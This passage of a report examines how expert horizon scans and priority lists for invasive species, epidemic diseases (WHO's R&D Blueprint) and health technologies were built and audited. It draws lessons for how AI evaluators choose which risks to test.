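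The same figures give a rough base rate. The panel considered 591 species and left 499 off the list. Even if it had rejected all 112 of the unlisted species that arrived, only 22 per cent of its rejected species would have arrived, compared with 34 per cent of the listed ones. The true gap is probably wider, because the panel presumably never considered some of the 112. This is better evidence of skill than the annual conservation scan offers, since its organisers did not follow up the issues they rejected.

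The panel may have missed these species because, in 2013, there was no information about their effects or their route to Britain, or because no participant knew that group of organisms. A deeper problem is that the panel mostly drew on species that had already invaded somewhere else. Peyton and colleagues cite an estimate that a quarter of invasive species worldwide have no such record. For example, nobody foresaw the Asian hornet's arrival in France in 2004. By the time the British panel met, it only had to notice that the hornet was heading north.

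Peyton and colleagues also mention that species on other countries' lists have arrived, including at least four in Cyprus and two each in Ireland and Italy. Without the number of misses and false alarms, these successes are weak evidence of how well the scans worked.

### The later British and European scans

The first scan for the European Union added a fourth score, for how fast a species would spread, which raised the maximum total to 625. *Developing a list of invasive alien species likely to threaten biodiversity* (Roy, Bacher and colleagues, 2018) reports that experts reduced 329 species to 66 that were not yet established in the EU. Their final categories followed the scores even less closely than the British panel's had. They rated two plants, Senegal tea and Japanese climbing fern, "high" although both scored the full 625, and rated the black striped mussel "very high" with a score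 of 216.

The European scan selects candidates for the full risk assessments that the EU carries out before adding a species to its legal list of invasive species. This closely parallels choosing AI risks for evaluation, because experts use quick judgements to decide which candidates should get an assessment that takes much more time and resources.

When the EU repeated the exercise, the organisers started from a much larger pool of 8,857 species, compiled from earlier scans, databases and other sources (European Commission, *Invasive Alien Species Horizon Scanning in support of implementation of Regulation 1143/2014*, 2025). They removed species that were native to the EU, already widespread there or covered by other rules, then removed land species that could not survive its climate. Expert groups cut the remaining 4,053 to 667. At least two experts independently scored each of these, and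 a workshop in November 2024 produced a final list of 165 species, 57 of them in the highest threat category.

Britain repeated its own scan in 2019 and 2025. *Horizon-scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity* (Roy, Rorke and colleagues, 2025) lists 145 species. The participants asked for a critical review of why earlier lists had left out some species that later arrived, such as the blood cockle. They also took account of preventive action. The American bullfrog had the top score for arrival in 2019, but the panel lowered it to 4 after the EU banned bullfrog sales, and the species is no longer in the top 20.

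Both 2025 scans drew on earlier scans for their longlists. This saves a great deal of work, but makes it easier to overlook a species that every previous panel missed. In *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins*, Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2026) describe a related circularity, in which experts often list species because they are already known invaders, so the lists are not independent of existing knowledge.

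### People find what they look for

The audit counted only recorded arrivals, so its results depend partly on who was looking. Seven of the nine land invertebrates on the British list were recorded as arriving, but only two of the 18 freshwater ones. Land insects may reach Britain more easily, or people may be more likely to notice an unfamiliar beetle in a garden than an unfamiliar shrimp in a canal. The greater white-toothed shrew reached Britain before 2015, but nobody identified it there until 2022, from a photograph of one that a cat had killed.

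Listing a species also makes people look harder for it. After the 2013 scan, British officials set up an alert system for the Asian hornet and encouraged the public to report sightings. Between 2016 and 2023 this brought in 118 records, and teams destroyed 109 nests. Far fewer people would have been watching for an unlisted wasp arriving in the same years. Haubrock and colleagues accept that concentrating surveillance on high-risk species is sensible, but they object to treating the resulting detections as proof that a scan reduces risk.

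This effect alone could produce the gap between listed and rejected species. Suppose the panel had no skill, so that 40 per cent of both groups arrived, and people noticed 85 per cent of the listed arrivals but only 55 per cent of the others. The recorded rates would then be 34 and 22 per cent, the same as in the British scan. Nobody has measured how much more likely people were to notice listed species, so the size of the distortion is unknown. The same could happen with AI. If evaluators test only for the dangers on their list, any dangers they find will be on it, and the list will look more accurate than it is.

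Successful prevention complicates the count, as it did with the Arctic fishing agreement. Roy and colleagues credit early detection and rapid response with stopping the hornet from establishing, so an auditor who counted only established species would class the hornet as a false alarm. The scan's share of the credit is also unclear, because Britain had already drawn up contingency plans when the hornet reached France.

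Haubrock and colleagues want to know whether a scan reduces harm compared with having no scan, for example by shortening the time it takes to eradicate a new arrival. They warn that prediction achieves little unless someone has the money and staff to respond. The organisers usually pay only for travel and subsistence, but this leaves out the volunteers' time, which was worth almost £1 million in one scan of 13 British overseas territories.

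### Harm can take much longer than ten years

Even a perfect record of arrivals would not show whether the panel was right about harm, which can take decades or even centuries to appear. Oxford ragwort escaped from the Oxford Botanic Gardens in the 1700s but only began to spread in the mid-1900s, possibly helped by new transport links and wartime bomb sites.

The brown seaweed *Rugulopteryx okamurae*, which the British panel placed in its top 20 in 2025, behaved similarly. It reached a lagoon in southern France in 2002 and did no visible damage there for 13 years. After a separate introduction at the Strait of Gibraltar in 2015, it quickly smothered reefs and caused enormous ecological and economic damage. An audit ten years after its arrival in France would have classed it as harmless.

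## The World Health Organization's lists of priority diseases

The World Health Organization (WHO) keeps a list of diseases that urgently need research before they cause an international emergency. The list is part of the R&D Blueprint, a programme that WHO's member states requested in May 2015. A disease qualifies only if it could cause such an emergency and doctors have few or no vaccines, drugs or tests for it. WHO long excluded influenza, tuberculosis and HIV because large research programmes already covered them.

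A list like this is closer to what AI evaluators need than a list of the worst dangers, because the experts consider the value of further work on each disease. But that also adds another possible source of error, because the experts have to judge whether the existing work is good enough.

WHO published its first list in December 2015. It put three diseases in a lower tier, according to Infection Control Today's *WHO Issues List of Top Emerging Diseases Likely to Cause Major Epidemics*: chikungunya, Zika and severe fever with thrombocytopenia syndrome (SFTS), a tick-borne disease. The experts who drew up the list had identified Zika but underrated its urgency. Less than eight weeks after the list was published, WHO declared an international emergency over birth defects linked to Zika.

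### Triage in the 2017 review

WHO used a much more formal method for the second list. *World Health Organization Methodology to Prioritize Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Si Mehand, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes and tests that method. A committee of 24 experts met in Geneva in January 2017. Si Mehand and colleagues count 18 from Europe and the Americas, four from Africa and two from Asia. None represented WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, although doctors had first identified Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) there.

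The committee considered 18 diseases in WHO's *2017 Annual review of diseases prioritized under the Research and Development Blueprint* (2017). Eight were on the main 2015 list and went straight to a detailed comparison. The committee scored the other ten from 0 to 1,000, using a procedure that WHO adapted from the annual conservation scan. A disease scored 1,000 if it had clear epidemic potential and no countermeasures in development, and 0 if effective countermeasures were widely available or it had no epidemic potential. Members scored the diseases, discussed each one and then scored them again.

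| Disease | Mean score, before and after discussion | Share scoring it above 500 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFTS | 505 → 656 | 63% → 67% | Compared in detail |
| South American haemorrhagic fevers | 487 → 528 | 58% → 67% | Compared in detail |
| Plague | 361 → 489 | 26% → 44% | Compared in detail |
| Mayaro | 443 → 461 | 37% → 22% | Too little known |
| Yellow fever | 423 → 394 | 42% → 44% | Has its own programme |
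| Chandipura | 350 → 350 | 11% → 33% | Too little known |
| Usutu | 387 → 344 | 32% → 22% | Too little known |
| Kyasanur Forest disease | 408 → 300 | 32% → 11% | Too little known |
| Oropouche | 376 → 283 | 32% → 11% | Too little known |
| Dengue | 361 → 267 | 32% → 11% | Has its own programme |

WHO says the discussion notably affected the scores and points out that the share of people scoring Chandipura virus highly tripled. But the first-round percentages fit 19 scorers, while the second-round percentages are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests that only nine people scored in that round. If so, support for Chandipura rose from two people to three, and the scores may have changed as much because of who answered as because anyone changed their mind.

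The committee set five diseases aside because it did not know enough about them. This is a defensible way to allocate vaccine funding, since developers need to know what they are making a vaccine against, but it means that a disease could be left out because nobody had studied it. Zika and hantavirus diseases were added to the comparison, although the report gives no triage score for either, which brought the total to 13.

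### Criteria and weights

The committee compared the 13 diseases on 39 questions under eight criteria. A separate group of experts had weighted the criteria two months earlier, so that committee members could not adjust the weights to suit a favourite disease. After the 2017 review, WHO dropped one criterion and had a wider group reweight the rest. The table shows the number of questions in 2017, from Si Mehand and colleagues, and the 2018 weights.

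| Criterion | Questions in 2017 | Weight in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-to-human transmission | 7 | 23.87% |
| Severity or fatality rate | 2 | 16.25% |
| Public health context of the affected area | 2 | 13.78% |
| Potential societal impacts | 5 | 12.85% |
| Evolutionary potential | 3 | 12.58% |
| Other factors, such as risk to health workers | 5 | 11.51% |
| Contact between people and animals | 7 | 9.16% |
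| Lack of medical countermeasures | 8 | Dropped |

The questions under each criterion share its weight equally, which has odd effects. With these questions and weights, whether routine surveillance would overlook a disease counts for 6.9 per cent of the total, but whether the disease spreads widely between people counts for only 3.4 per cent, because that question shares its criterion with six others. The ranking therefore depended on how the questions were written as well as on the weights that people debated.

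Some questions also worked badly. A few were about whether a disease spreads between people at all, and others were about how much it spreads, so diseases that rarely spread between people scored higher than the committee expected. Members also interpreted some of the statements differently from one another.

### The analytic hierarchy process

WHO combined the answers with the analytic hierarchy process, a kind of multi-criteria decision analysis developed by Thomas Saaty. In its standard form, people compare options two at a time and judge how many times more important one is than the other. WHO's experts compared the criteria this way, but 13 diseases and 39 questions would have required each expert to make more than 3,000 comparisons. So they placed each disease on a slider from 0 to 10, and a computer worked out the comparisons.

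Suppose an expert answers one question by placing disease A at 7, B at 5 and C at 4. The computer takes the gap between two diseases' scores and adds one. A leads B by two points, so it counts as three times as high.

| | Compared with A | Compared with B | Compared with C | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 62% |
| Disease B | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 24% |
| Disease C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 14% |

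The computer calculates the shares by dividing each number by its column total and then averaging along the row. For A, this means averaging 1/1.58, 3/4.5 and 4/7. The computer then multiplies each share by the question's weight and adds the results. If a second question reversed the order, and the two questions had weights of 60 and 40 per cent, A would finish with 43 per cent, C with 33 and B with 24.

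The shares depend only on the gaps between sliders, so placing the diseases at 9, 7 and 6 would give the same result. WHO wanted this because there is no agreed standard for what counts as, for example, a high level of social disruption. However, the formula turns small gaps into large ratios. In the example, disease A had 44 per cent of the slider points but received 62 per cent of the score, and nothing about the diseases justifies an exaggeration of that size.

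The ratios are also slightly inconsistent. A counts as three times B and B as twice C, so A should be six times C, but the formula gives four. Si Mehand and colleagues describe a check for such discrepancies, which treats a consistency ratio above 10 per cent as too high. The example passes, with a ratio under 2 per cent.

WHO used a geometric mean to combine the experts' comparisons. For two experts, this is the square root of the product of their numbers. If one expert rates disease A four times as high as disease B and another rates it a quarter as high, the geometric mean is 1, so the two diseases are rated equally. An ordinary average would be 2.125 whether A was compared with B or B with A, so each disease would appear to be rated more than twice as high as the other.

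The final score is a sum, so a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. A disease that hardly spreads between people can still rank high if it is deadly and frightening. The British panel on invasive species multiplied its scores instead.

### The last round of discussion

The calculation put Ebola, Marburg, MERS, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and Zika near the top, and the committee accepted them at once. The later journal article also includes Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever in this group. The experts disagreed so much about the other diseases that the ranges around the scores overlapped, so the committee discussed them again in another Delphi round.

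After much debate, the committee removed plague because doctors already had several countermeasures and more were in late development. It also removed hantavirus diseases, which members considered less dangerous than the rest. SFTS and the South American fevers had scored in the same bottom group but stayed on the list. The committee therefore used the scores to settle the easy cases and relied on argument for the hard ones, much as the conservation and invasive species panels did.

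### What the sensitivity tests can show

A sensitivity analysis tests how much a result changes when its assumptions change. Si Mehand and colleagues tested the weights in four ways.

| Change to the weights | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|
| All criteria equal | Lassa fever and Rift Valley fever swapped places |
| One criterion removed at a time | Much smaller than the effect on the scores |
| Each weight raised by 20% | No notable change |
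| High weights doubled | Minimal change |

They also ran the data through another ranking program, SMART Vaccines, got the same three groups of diseases, and concluded that the ranking is robust. It is certainly robust to changes in the weights, so the committee would have gained nothing by debating whether severity should count for 16 or 20 per cent.

The tests also showed that removing the criterion for lack of medical countermeasures, or doubling its already high weight, changed almost nothing. Nearly all the diseases lacked countermeasures because that was a condition for considering them, so the criterion could not distinguish between them. WHO sensibly made it part of the initial screening in 2018.

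But every test, including the one with SMART Vaccines, reused the same experts' answers. If recent headlines led those experts to give a disease one extra point on every criterion, its weighted average would rise by one point whatever the weights were, because the weights add up to one. Changing the weights therefore could not reveal the error, and the distorted ranking would look very stable because the disease would score higher than the others on every criterion.

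Recall bias, the tendency to give higher scores to threats that have recently been in the news or in one's own experience, may have distorted WHO's scores. Si Mehand and colleagues report that the diseases with the most support in 2017 had all caused recent major outbreaks, and that committee members worried that Ebola's high scores on several criteria reflected this bias.

The evidence does not prove that the scores were wrong, because a recent epidemic is also good evidence that a disease can cause one, and SARS ranked high even though its epidemic had ended in 2003. WHO could have tested for recall bias by having some experts score descriptions of the diseases with the names removed. Si Mehand and colleagues propose independent reviews of each disease, a briefing on recall bias before scoring and, in the longer term, a statistical correction for recent emergencies. Recall bias is likely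 to be at least as bad for AI risks, since an incident can dominate the field's attention for weeks while evaluators are choosing their next test.

### Disease X

WHO widened the search for the next list by asking more than 90 experts to propose two diseases each, and it prepared a background document on every shortlisted disease, as WHO's *2018 Annual review of diseases prioritized under the Research and Development Blueprint* (2018) describes. About half of the 2017 committee members returned. The scores overlapped again, so the committee used them only to pick out four low-scoring diseases for further debate. Of these, it kept Rift Valley fever and left out SFTS, chikungunya and a group of emerging enteroviruses.

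The final entry on the 2018 list was "Disease X". *The WHO R&D Blueprint* (Si Mehand, Al-Shorbaji and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to cause disease in people. It also covers a known pathogen that has become more severe or more contagious. The 2017 list had already ended with a clause for any new disease that WHO's procedures might identify, so the main change in 2018 was the memorable name.

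Disease X is useful because it justifies work that doesn't depend on knowing the pathogen, such as developing vaccine technology that manufacturers can quickly adapt. Without funding for such work, it would be little more than an admission that the list is incomplete. It is worthless as a forecast, because any unexpected epidemic would confirm it. Evaluators scanning for AI risks could similarly reserve some testing time for dangers that nobody has listed.

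### From single pathogens to families

WHO had planned to review the list every year, but the next review did not start until late 2022. Over 200 scientists from 54 countries then assessed 1,652 pathogens in 28 viral families and one group of bacteria, and WHO reported the results in *Pathogens Prioritization* (2024).

For each family of pathogens, a separate group of experts first dropped those with very little epidemic potential. Members then used the Delphi method to rate each remaining pathogen's risk from 1 to 5, with the option of answering that the data were insufficient. A committee met in Rio de Janeiro in May 2024 to settle the results, as CIDRAP's *Global leaders stress importance of broad-based, cooperative research* describes.

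The committee rated 11 viral families and the bacteria as high risk. It named more than 30 priority pathogens, as well as prototype pathogens, which researchers study as models for their relatives. Researchers hope that a vaccine design that works against a prototype will need only small changes to work against a new member of its family.

WHO supports this change with the "streetlight effect", named after the story of someone who looks for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. The lit area represents well-studied pathogens, but the next pandemic may come from a little-studied one, for example in a region with many animal species and few laboratories. Research on prototypes somewhat extends knowledge to less-studied pathogens, and WHO also wants basic research on every family, whatever its apparent risk.

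The argument is good and applies to WHO's own earlier reviews, in which the committee set diseases aside because it knew too little about them. The 2024 groups could instead mark such a pathogen as a "cause for concern". They still had to use current knowledge when they dropped pathogens at the start, so they could not entirely avoid the streetlight effect.

The broader approach also gives up some of the focus that a priority list is meant to provide. A funder who can pay for only three vaccines will get less help from a list of more than 30 names than from the 2018 list, which had eight. *Scoping review on the prioritisation of high-consequence infectious pathogens* found that such lists contain 18 items on average, ranging from five to 85.

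The meaning of the reserved place also changed. By 2024, "Pathogen X" could refer to a specific known pathogen that is not a threat now but could become one after plausible biological changes. This gives researchers a known pathogen to study, but "Pathogen X" no longer represents threats that nobody has thought of.

In April 2026 WHO and its partners published research plans for ten viral families and the bacteria, described in WHO's *R&D roadmaps for pathogen families to reduce uncertainty about the next pandemic* (2026). International research consortia led the work. As of March 2026, no consortium covered the families of influenza or chikungunya, although the committee had rated both families high risk. Influenza has had large programmes of its own for many years, which may explain its absence. The omission of chikungunya's family is harder to explain, especially since the consortia cover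 a family that the committee rated low risk.

### The lists and the emergencies

Between the 2018 review and the end of 2025, WHO declared four new international health emergencies. (The polio emergency dates from 2014.)

| Emergency | Declared | Position on WHO's latest list |
|---|---|---|
| Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | July 2019 | Named in 2018 |
| Covid-19 | January 2020 | Not named, but related to SARS and covered by Disease X |
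| Mpox | July 2022 | Absent in 2018 |
| Mpox, after a new surge in Africa | August 2024 | Named in the 2024 report |

Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and two of them were easy to foresee. Ebola had already caused an international emergency in 2014. Mpox had been spreading in central Africa for many months when WHO published the 2024 report on 30 July, and WHO declared the second mpox emergency 15 days later.

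Covid-19 is harder to score. The 2017 list included "other highly pathogenic coronaviral diseases", with SARS as an example, which would have covered it. In 2018 the committee preferred to name specific diseases, so it listed MERS and SARS and moved other dangerous coronaviruses to a second group, which experts were to watch and reconsider at the next annual review. Covid-19 arrived before that review. An auditor could call it a hit because the virus is a close relative of the SARS virus, or a miss because the committee had just taken unknown coronaviruses off the main list, but counting it as a hit for Disease X would be too generous.

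Studying the listed coronaviruses was still useful. Researchers at Oxford had tested a MERS vaccine in people, using the same technology they later used against Covid-19. This supports WHO's return to prioritizing virus families, though it doesn't show that the list led to the MERS vaccine research.

Mpox is the clearest example of a disease that the lists missed. In 2017 WHO grouped it with smallpox among the diseases that already had control programmes, funding or research under way. In 2018 the 20 additional candidates included aflatoxicosis, a form of poisoning from mouldy food, but not mpox, because too few experts had proposed it. Participants at the meeting still raised mpox, stressed its dangers and called for faster research and better surveillance, but it stayed off the priority list.

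The weights and calculations caused neither failure, because mpox never reached that stage. The limit of two nominations may have contributed. If all 90 experts had considered mpox the third most serious omission, it would have received no nominations. The judgement that existing programmes were enough also looks poor in hindsight. According to *Pathogens Prioritization*, the Blueprint began to support mpox research after the emergency because suitable countermeasures were lacking.

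Comparing lists would not have revealed the gap either. In its plan for the new review, WHO (2022) compared its 2018 list with four others, from Australia, the United States, Britain and the vaccine funder CEPI. The comparison has no entry for poxviruses, the family that includes mpox. Si Mehand and colleagues treated the similarity between WHO's 2017 list and other lists as a sign of consistency. But experts in different countries read the same journals and remember the same epidemics, so they can easily overlook the same disease.

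Like the conservation scientists, WHO's experts say they are not trying to predict the next event. But they also cite 2018 outbreaks of several listed diseases as evidence of the list's importance. One of their examples is Lassa fever in Nigeria, which returns every year and would have done so in 2018 whatever the list contained.

Anyone auditing these lists should also use the original documents, because later ones don't always match them. The 2022 plan counts chikungunya and plague among the pathogens identified in 2018, although the committee left both off that year's list. The 2018 meeting report describes chikungunya as the highest-scoring disease to miss the 2017 list, but the 2017 report gives no score for it.

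### Faster routes between reviews

New diseases can emerge between reviews, so WHO also has a "decision instrument", a decision tree for unknown diseases or known ones that behave unusually. Users work through the available information to decide whether the disease needs an emergency review or can wait for the next regular one. By the 2018 review, the instrument had not led to any additions to the list. WHO added Covid-19 in early 2020, when the danger was already becoming obvious. The instrument is a good idea, but it can only be used after someone notices that a disease is unusual.

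Britain's Human Animal Infections and Risk Surveillance group, founded in 2004, looks for such signs all year round. Officials from human health, animal health and food safety agencies meet every month to discuss reports of infections that might pass between animals and people. If an infection looks worrying, they assess it with two flow charts of mostly yes-or-no questions, one for the probability that people in the United Kingdom will catch it and the other for its likely impact. When the evidence doesn't settle a question, they can follow both branches and show how the result would differ.

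This is much cruder than WHO's calculation, but it suits an early warning system better. A few officials can complete an assessment quickly and repeat it when new evidence arrives, and a reader can see which answer led to the result. However, because officials judge each infection by itself, the charts do not show which of two moderate risks should get the remaining money.

### Preparing for the wrong version of a listed danger

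In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the United Kingdom had prepared for the wrong pandemic. A pandemic had been at or near the top of the government's risk assessments for years, but planners relied too heavily on a single scenario, an influenza outbreak. They assumed the disease would spread whatever anyone did, so they planned mainly to cope with illness and deaths and gave too little thought to stopping transmission.

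The UK government's 2017 National Risk Register had a separate entry for emerging infectious diseases, but it suggested that an outbreak might kill up to 100 people. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 in the country. Officials had also rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease on WHO's list, in a 2016 exercise called Alice. The exercise raised the need for contact tracing, quarantine and protective equipment, yet the country entered 2020 without a system that could test and trace people on a large scale.

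An AI company could make the same mistake if it listed cyberattacks as a risk but tested only whether a model helps a lone beginner, and the real attack then came from hundreds of AI agents working together. The Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on a single worst-case scenario for each risk and assess a wider range of scenarios, considering how far each could be prevented and how to deal with its effects.

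## Health technology scans that decide what gets assessed

Before a health service pays for a new medicine or device, an official body usually checks whether the benefits justify the cost. This check, called a health technology assessment, takes months, so some agencies scan for products nearing market and queue the relevant ones for assessment before they arrive. These scans, known as early awareness and alert systems, are the closest existing parallel to choosing AI evaluations, because each product is queued for a particular study. *Ready for the future?* (Vogler, 2022) identified six European countries that had such systems for medicines in 2019.

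### The EuroScan stages

Agencies that run these scans founded the EuroScan network in 1999 to share their methods. *Early Awareness and Alert Systems* (Gutierrez-Ibarluzea, Simpson and Benguria-Arrate, 2012) sets out the stages EuroScan members follow and reports a survey of 20 of them.

An agency first establishes who its customer is and when that customer needs the information, then looks for signals. Eleven of the 20 agencies searched internet sources themselves, and 15 relied at least partly on suggestions from expert groups, web forms or open calls. One of the sources they rated most relevant was EuroScan's own database, which lists technologies that other members have already prioritised. One agency's blind spots can spread to the others through it, as with the later invasive species lists.

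The agencies then filter out technologies that are irrelevant to the customer or will arrive outside the chosen period. Twelve agencies did this in-house, while others used scientific boards or individual experts, or left it to the customer. Eighteen then applied criteria to prioritise what remained. The most common criteria were the number of patients or burden of disease, the possible clinical benefit, the economic impact and the expected speed of adoption. Speed of adoption includes inappropriate adoption, so a treatment can gain priority because hospitals may take it up before anyone has shown that it works.

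The agency then writes an early assessment, which can range from a page or two to more than ten, and often has outsiders review it. Agencies that look further ahead have less evidence to put in these reports. Most agencies emailed their reports, and two kept them for internal use. The agency must also decide when new evidence would justify an update. *A scoping review of horizon scanning approaches* (O'Connor, Eastaugh and colleagues, 2025) includes a final stage in which the agency evaluates its own process.

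### How England's queue works

In England, the Innovation Observatory at Newcastle University scans for medicines on behalf of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides what the National Health Service (NHS) should fund. NICE's *Identifying new topics and updates of existing guidance* lists other sources of topics, including government policy and suggestions from professional bodies.

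The Observatory looks for technologies up to ten years from public use, but its medicines database concentrates on those that might be licensed within about five. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* (Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2023) explains how a medicine gets from the database to NICE. A "topic" is one medicine for one use, so a drug in trials for two cancers counts as two topics. To qualify, the medicine must be new or have a new use, and must fall within the remit of NICE's appraisal programmes. Until November 2021, the Observatory first sent NICE a short form on each topic expected to reach the market within three years. If NICE wanted to proceed, the Observatory wrote a full briefing 17 to 20 months before the expected approval. It now sends briefings up to 24 months before approval is expected.

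Suppose a company expects approval on 1 January 2029. The Observatory would send its briefing around January 2027. A standard NICE appraisal takes at least 245 days after formal referral, so it would have to start by 1 May 2028 to finish by the approval date. That leaves about 16 months to define the question and make the referral. If NICE recommends the medicine, the NHS normally has three months to start funding it.

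The Observatory submitted 693 topics between April 2017 and October 2021, or about 150 a year. Khan and colleagues traced what had become of them by November 2021.

| Status in November 2021 | Topics |
|---|---|
| NICE still defining the scope | 137 |
| Appraisal proposed | 149 |
| Appraisal in progress | 133 |
| Guidance published | 70 |
| Suspended or terminated | 137 |
| Returned to the Observatory for monitoring | 27 |
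| Not prioritised by NICE | 40 |

NICE prioritised 94 per cent of the topics, which suggests that the Observatory had already removed most of what NICE would have rejected. It also means that the expected approval date largely determines the order in which topics are assessed. Singapore's system is far more selective. *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons* (Ng, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that the country's scanners identified 1,703 medical technologies between 2020 and 2023 and that the agency assessed 20 in depth.

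Only a tenth of the English topics had led to published guidance, but this understates the success rate because many of the medicines were still a year or more from approval. Of the 207 topics that had either led to guidance or stopped, a third had led to guidance. Even that is probably too low, since a company can withdraw at any time while guidance takes years. Published guidance also doesn't mean that patients received the medicine, because NICE can decide against it.

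Most of the 70 topics with published guidance concerned new uses for medicines that were already licensed. This was true of 85 per cent of the single-drug treatments, and 15 of the 18 combinations consisted entirely of such medicines. A conservation panel might have rejected many of these topics as too familiar, but NICE needs to know about them because it has to assess a known drug for each new use.

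### Did the important technologies get flagged?

The most direct test of accuracy, *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004), examined predictions by the National Horizon Scanning Centre, then the main British system. It treated each prediction of impact like the result of a medical test and compared it with experts' opinions of the technology's actual impact three to five years later.

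The centre had flagged 71 per cent of the technologies that turned out to matter and had correctly passed over 73 per cent of those that did not. Only 14 per cent of the flagged technologies mattered in the end. The following counts are a reconstruction that fits the published percentages:

| | Mattered later | Did not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 |

The centre's predictions were informative, since a technology it flagged was about six times as likely to matter as one it passed over. Simpson and colleagues also report that 98 per cent of the technologies not flagged turned out not to matter, but important technologies were so rare that a centre that flagged nothing would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

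The result for important technologies is very uncertain because there were only seven of them. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 36 to 92 per cent, and one more miss would have lowered the figure from 71 to 57 per cent. The study also tested predictions, so it presumably could not count technologies that the centre never noticed, which would be the worst misses.

Simpson and colleagues considered the accuracy acceptable, which is reasonable if a false alarm leads only to a short briefing. They also cautioned that expert opinion is an imperfect standard and that the centre's warnings may have reduced a technology's impact, since controlling adoption is one of the system's main purposes. A successful warning could therefore look like a false alarm, as with Arctic fishing.

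Spanish data give a rough idea of how many flagged technologies later receive a full assessment. In *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025) looked at 338 non-drug technologies that Spain's national programme identified between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of those found through the three main sources, 31 per cent had received a full assessment, and scanners had identified each one three years before its assessment. Three years is useful notice, but the analysis, like the review of the first conservation list, did not count technologies that the scanners missed. The listing may also have prompted some of the assessments.

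The Singapore evaluation is even weaker. Ng and colleagues found that 14 of the 20 technologies assessed in depth belonged to fields on a Canadian agency's list of top trends. These fields were broad, such as wearables and AI for diagnosis, so a high overlap is unsurprising.

### Companies' forecasts of their own approval dates

England's assessment queue depends on knowing when a medicine will be licensed, and the company developing it should know best. *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions* (Doos, Ward and colleagues, 2016) compared companies' confidential forecasts with the actual dates for 123 medicines licensed in Europe between 2009 and 2013. The study, from the Birmingham centre that supplied NICE before the Observatory did, counted a forecast as accurate if it was within a month of the actual date.

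Companies accurately forecast 44 per cent of their licence application dates, but only 24 per cent of the dates they received a licence. They have some control over when they apply, but when they receive a licence depends mainly on the regulator. When companies were too optimistic about when a new drug would be licensed, they were wrong by about ten months on average.

| Time between forecast and licence | Forecasts | Accurate | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic |
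|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | 19 | 32% | 47% | 21% |
| 13 to 24 months | 44 | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| More than 24 months | 45 | 20% | 67% | 13% |

Forecasts made closer to licensing were only slightly more accurate. Doos and colleagues write in their abstract that almost two-thirds of forecasts from the last two years before licensing were accurate, but in their data the figure is 17 out of 63, or 27 per cent. Two-thirds is the share of all accurate forecasts that came from those two years. Companies became less optimistic as the licensing date approached, and this change was clearer than the gain in accuracy.

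These results probably make the companies' forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the study covers only medicines that got a licence. It leaves out drugs that companies forecast a date for and then abandoned, and those forecasts were more wrong than any in the table. The centre also had no company forecast on file for 71 of the 194 medicines and new uses licensed in those years, though it may have known about some of them from other sources.

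Optimistic forecasts of when a medicine will arrive do less damage here than they might elsewhere. If a medicine arrives ten months late, NICE has started too early and can wait. Premature submission was the most common reason NICE returned topics to the Observatory. An early arrival is more of a problem because it leaves less time for an assessment.

### The 2019 review of methods

Health care still has no agreed best method for horizon scanning, despite decades of practice. *Scanning the horizon* (Hines, Yu and colleagues, 2019) reviewed about 100 publications from 2008 to 2018, mostly on health care and biomedicine. Scanners commonly relied on scientific literature, expert groups and Delphi exercises, and worked mostly by hand or with limited automation. One less common method was an online market in which participants "bought" a limited number of signals, and the resulting prices determined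 the signals' priority.

Hines and colleagues concluded that it was too early to recommend a single approach, partly because so few scanners had assessed how well their methods worked. They suggested combining at least two methods, which is a sensible precaution but isn't evidence that a combination is more accurate. They also found that scanning reports had rarely informed policy directly and systematically, which makes England's arrangement with NICE unusual.

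Hines and colleagues say a long-term evaluation should examine, among other things, whether people used the information, whether the projections were accurate, whether scanners found technologies in time, and which criteria best predicted impact. The last question would be especially valuable for AI, because the answer would help evaluators decide which scores to trust. Answering it requires scanners to record their scores and reasons, but many do not report even the basics. O'Connor and colleagues reviewed five studies that scanned for new research methods, and none clearly reported how the scanners had filtered their signals.

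The review also found that biomedical scanning is biased towards promising innovations. A health service mostly wants to know which new products might help patients, so its criteria may work poorly for finding dangers.

### Confidential information from companies

Public sources don't contain everything a scanner needs, and companies may not want competitors to know when they plan to launch a drug. Nine of the 20 agencies in the EuroScan survey contacted companies or other developers. In Britain, companies enter details of medicines in development in UK PharmaScan, a database that all the national scanning organisations use. The Observatory first finds a medicine through trial registries, news reports or meetings with companies, then checks it against PharmaScan.

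The Observatory keeps the combined information in an internal database. Khan, Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues (2025), in *OP45 Adapting To Change*, report that since 2019 it has also given NICE a confidential, searchable dashboard showing the medicines it is monitoring. The Observatory had by then sent more than 1,200 briefings since 2017. Confidential forecasts can still be audited. Doos and colleagues used them but published only the combined results, so readers learned how accurate companies were without seeing any one company's plans.

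Companies have a good reason to cooperate because they want the NHS to buy their medicines. When a company approaches NICE about an assessment, NICE sends the company to the Observatory and asks the company to use PharmaScan. Some companies still don't engage, and in a few of these cases the Observatory estimated the timing from news reports and the phase, location and completion date of the trials.

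A company that cooperates can still change its plans later. Most of the 137 suspended or terminated topics stopped because the company withdrew its licence application or did not send evidence to NICE. In their 2023 analysis, Khan and colleagues call such decisions "wild cards", but about a fifth of all topics stopped, so the decisions are too common for that name. The Observatory could use past withdrawals to estimate how likely each topic is to stop. Khan and colleagues similarly suggest looking for early signs that would let scanners mark a topic as uncertain.

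### Why AI gives less notice

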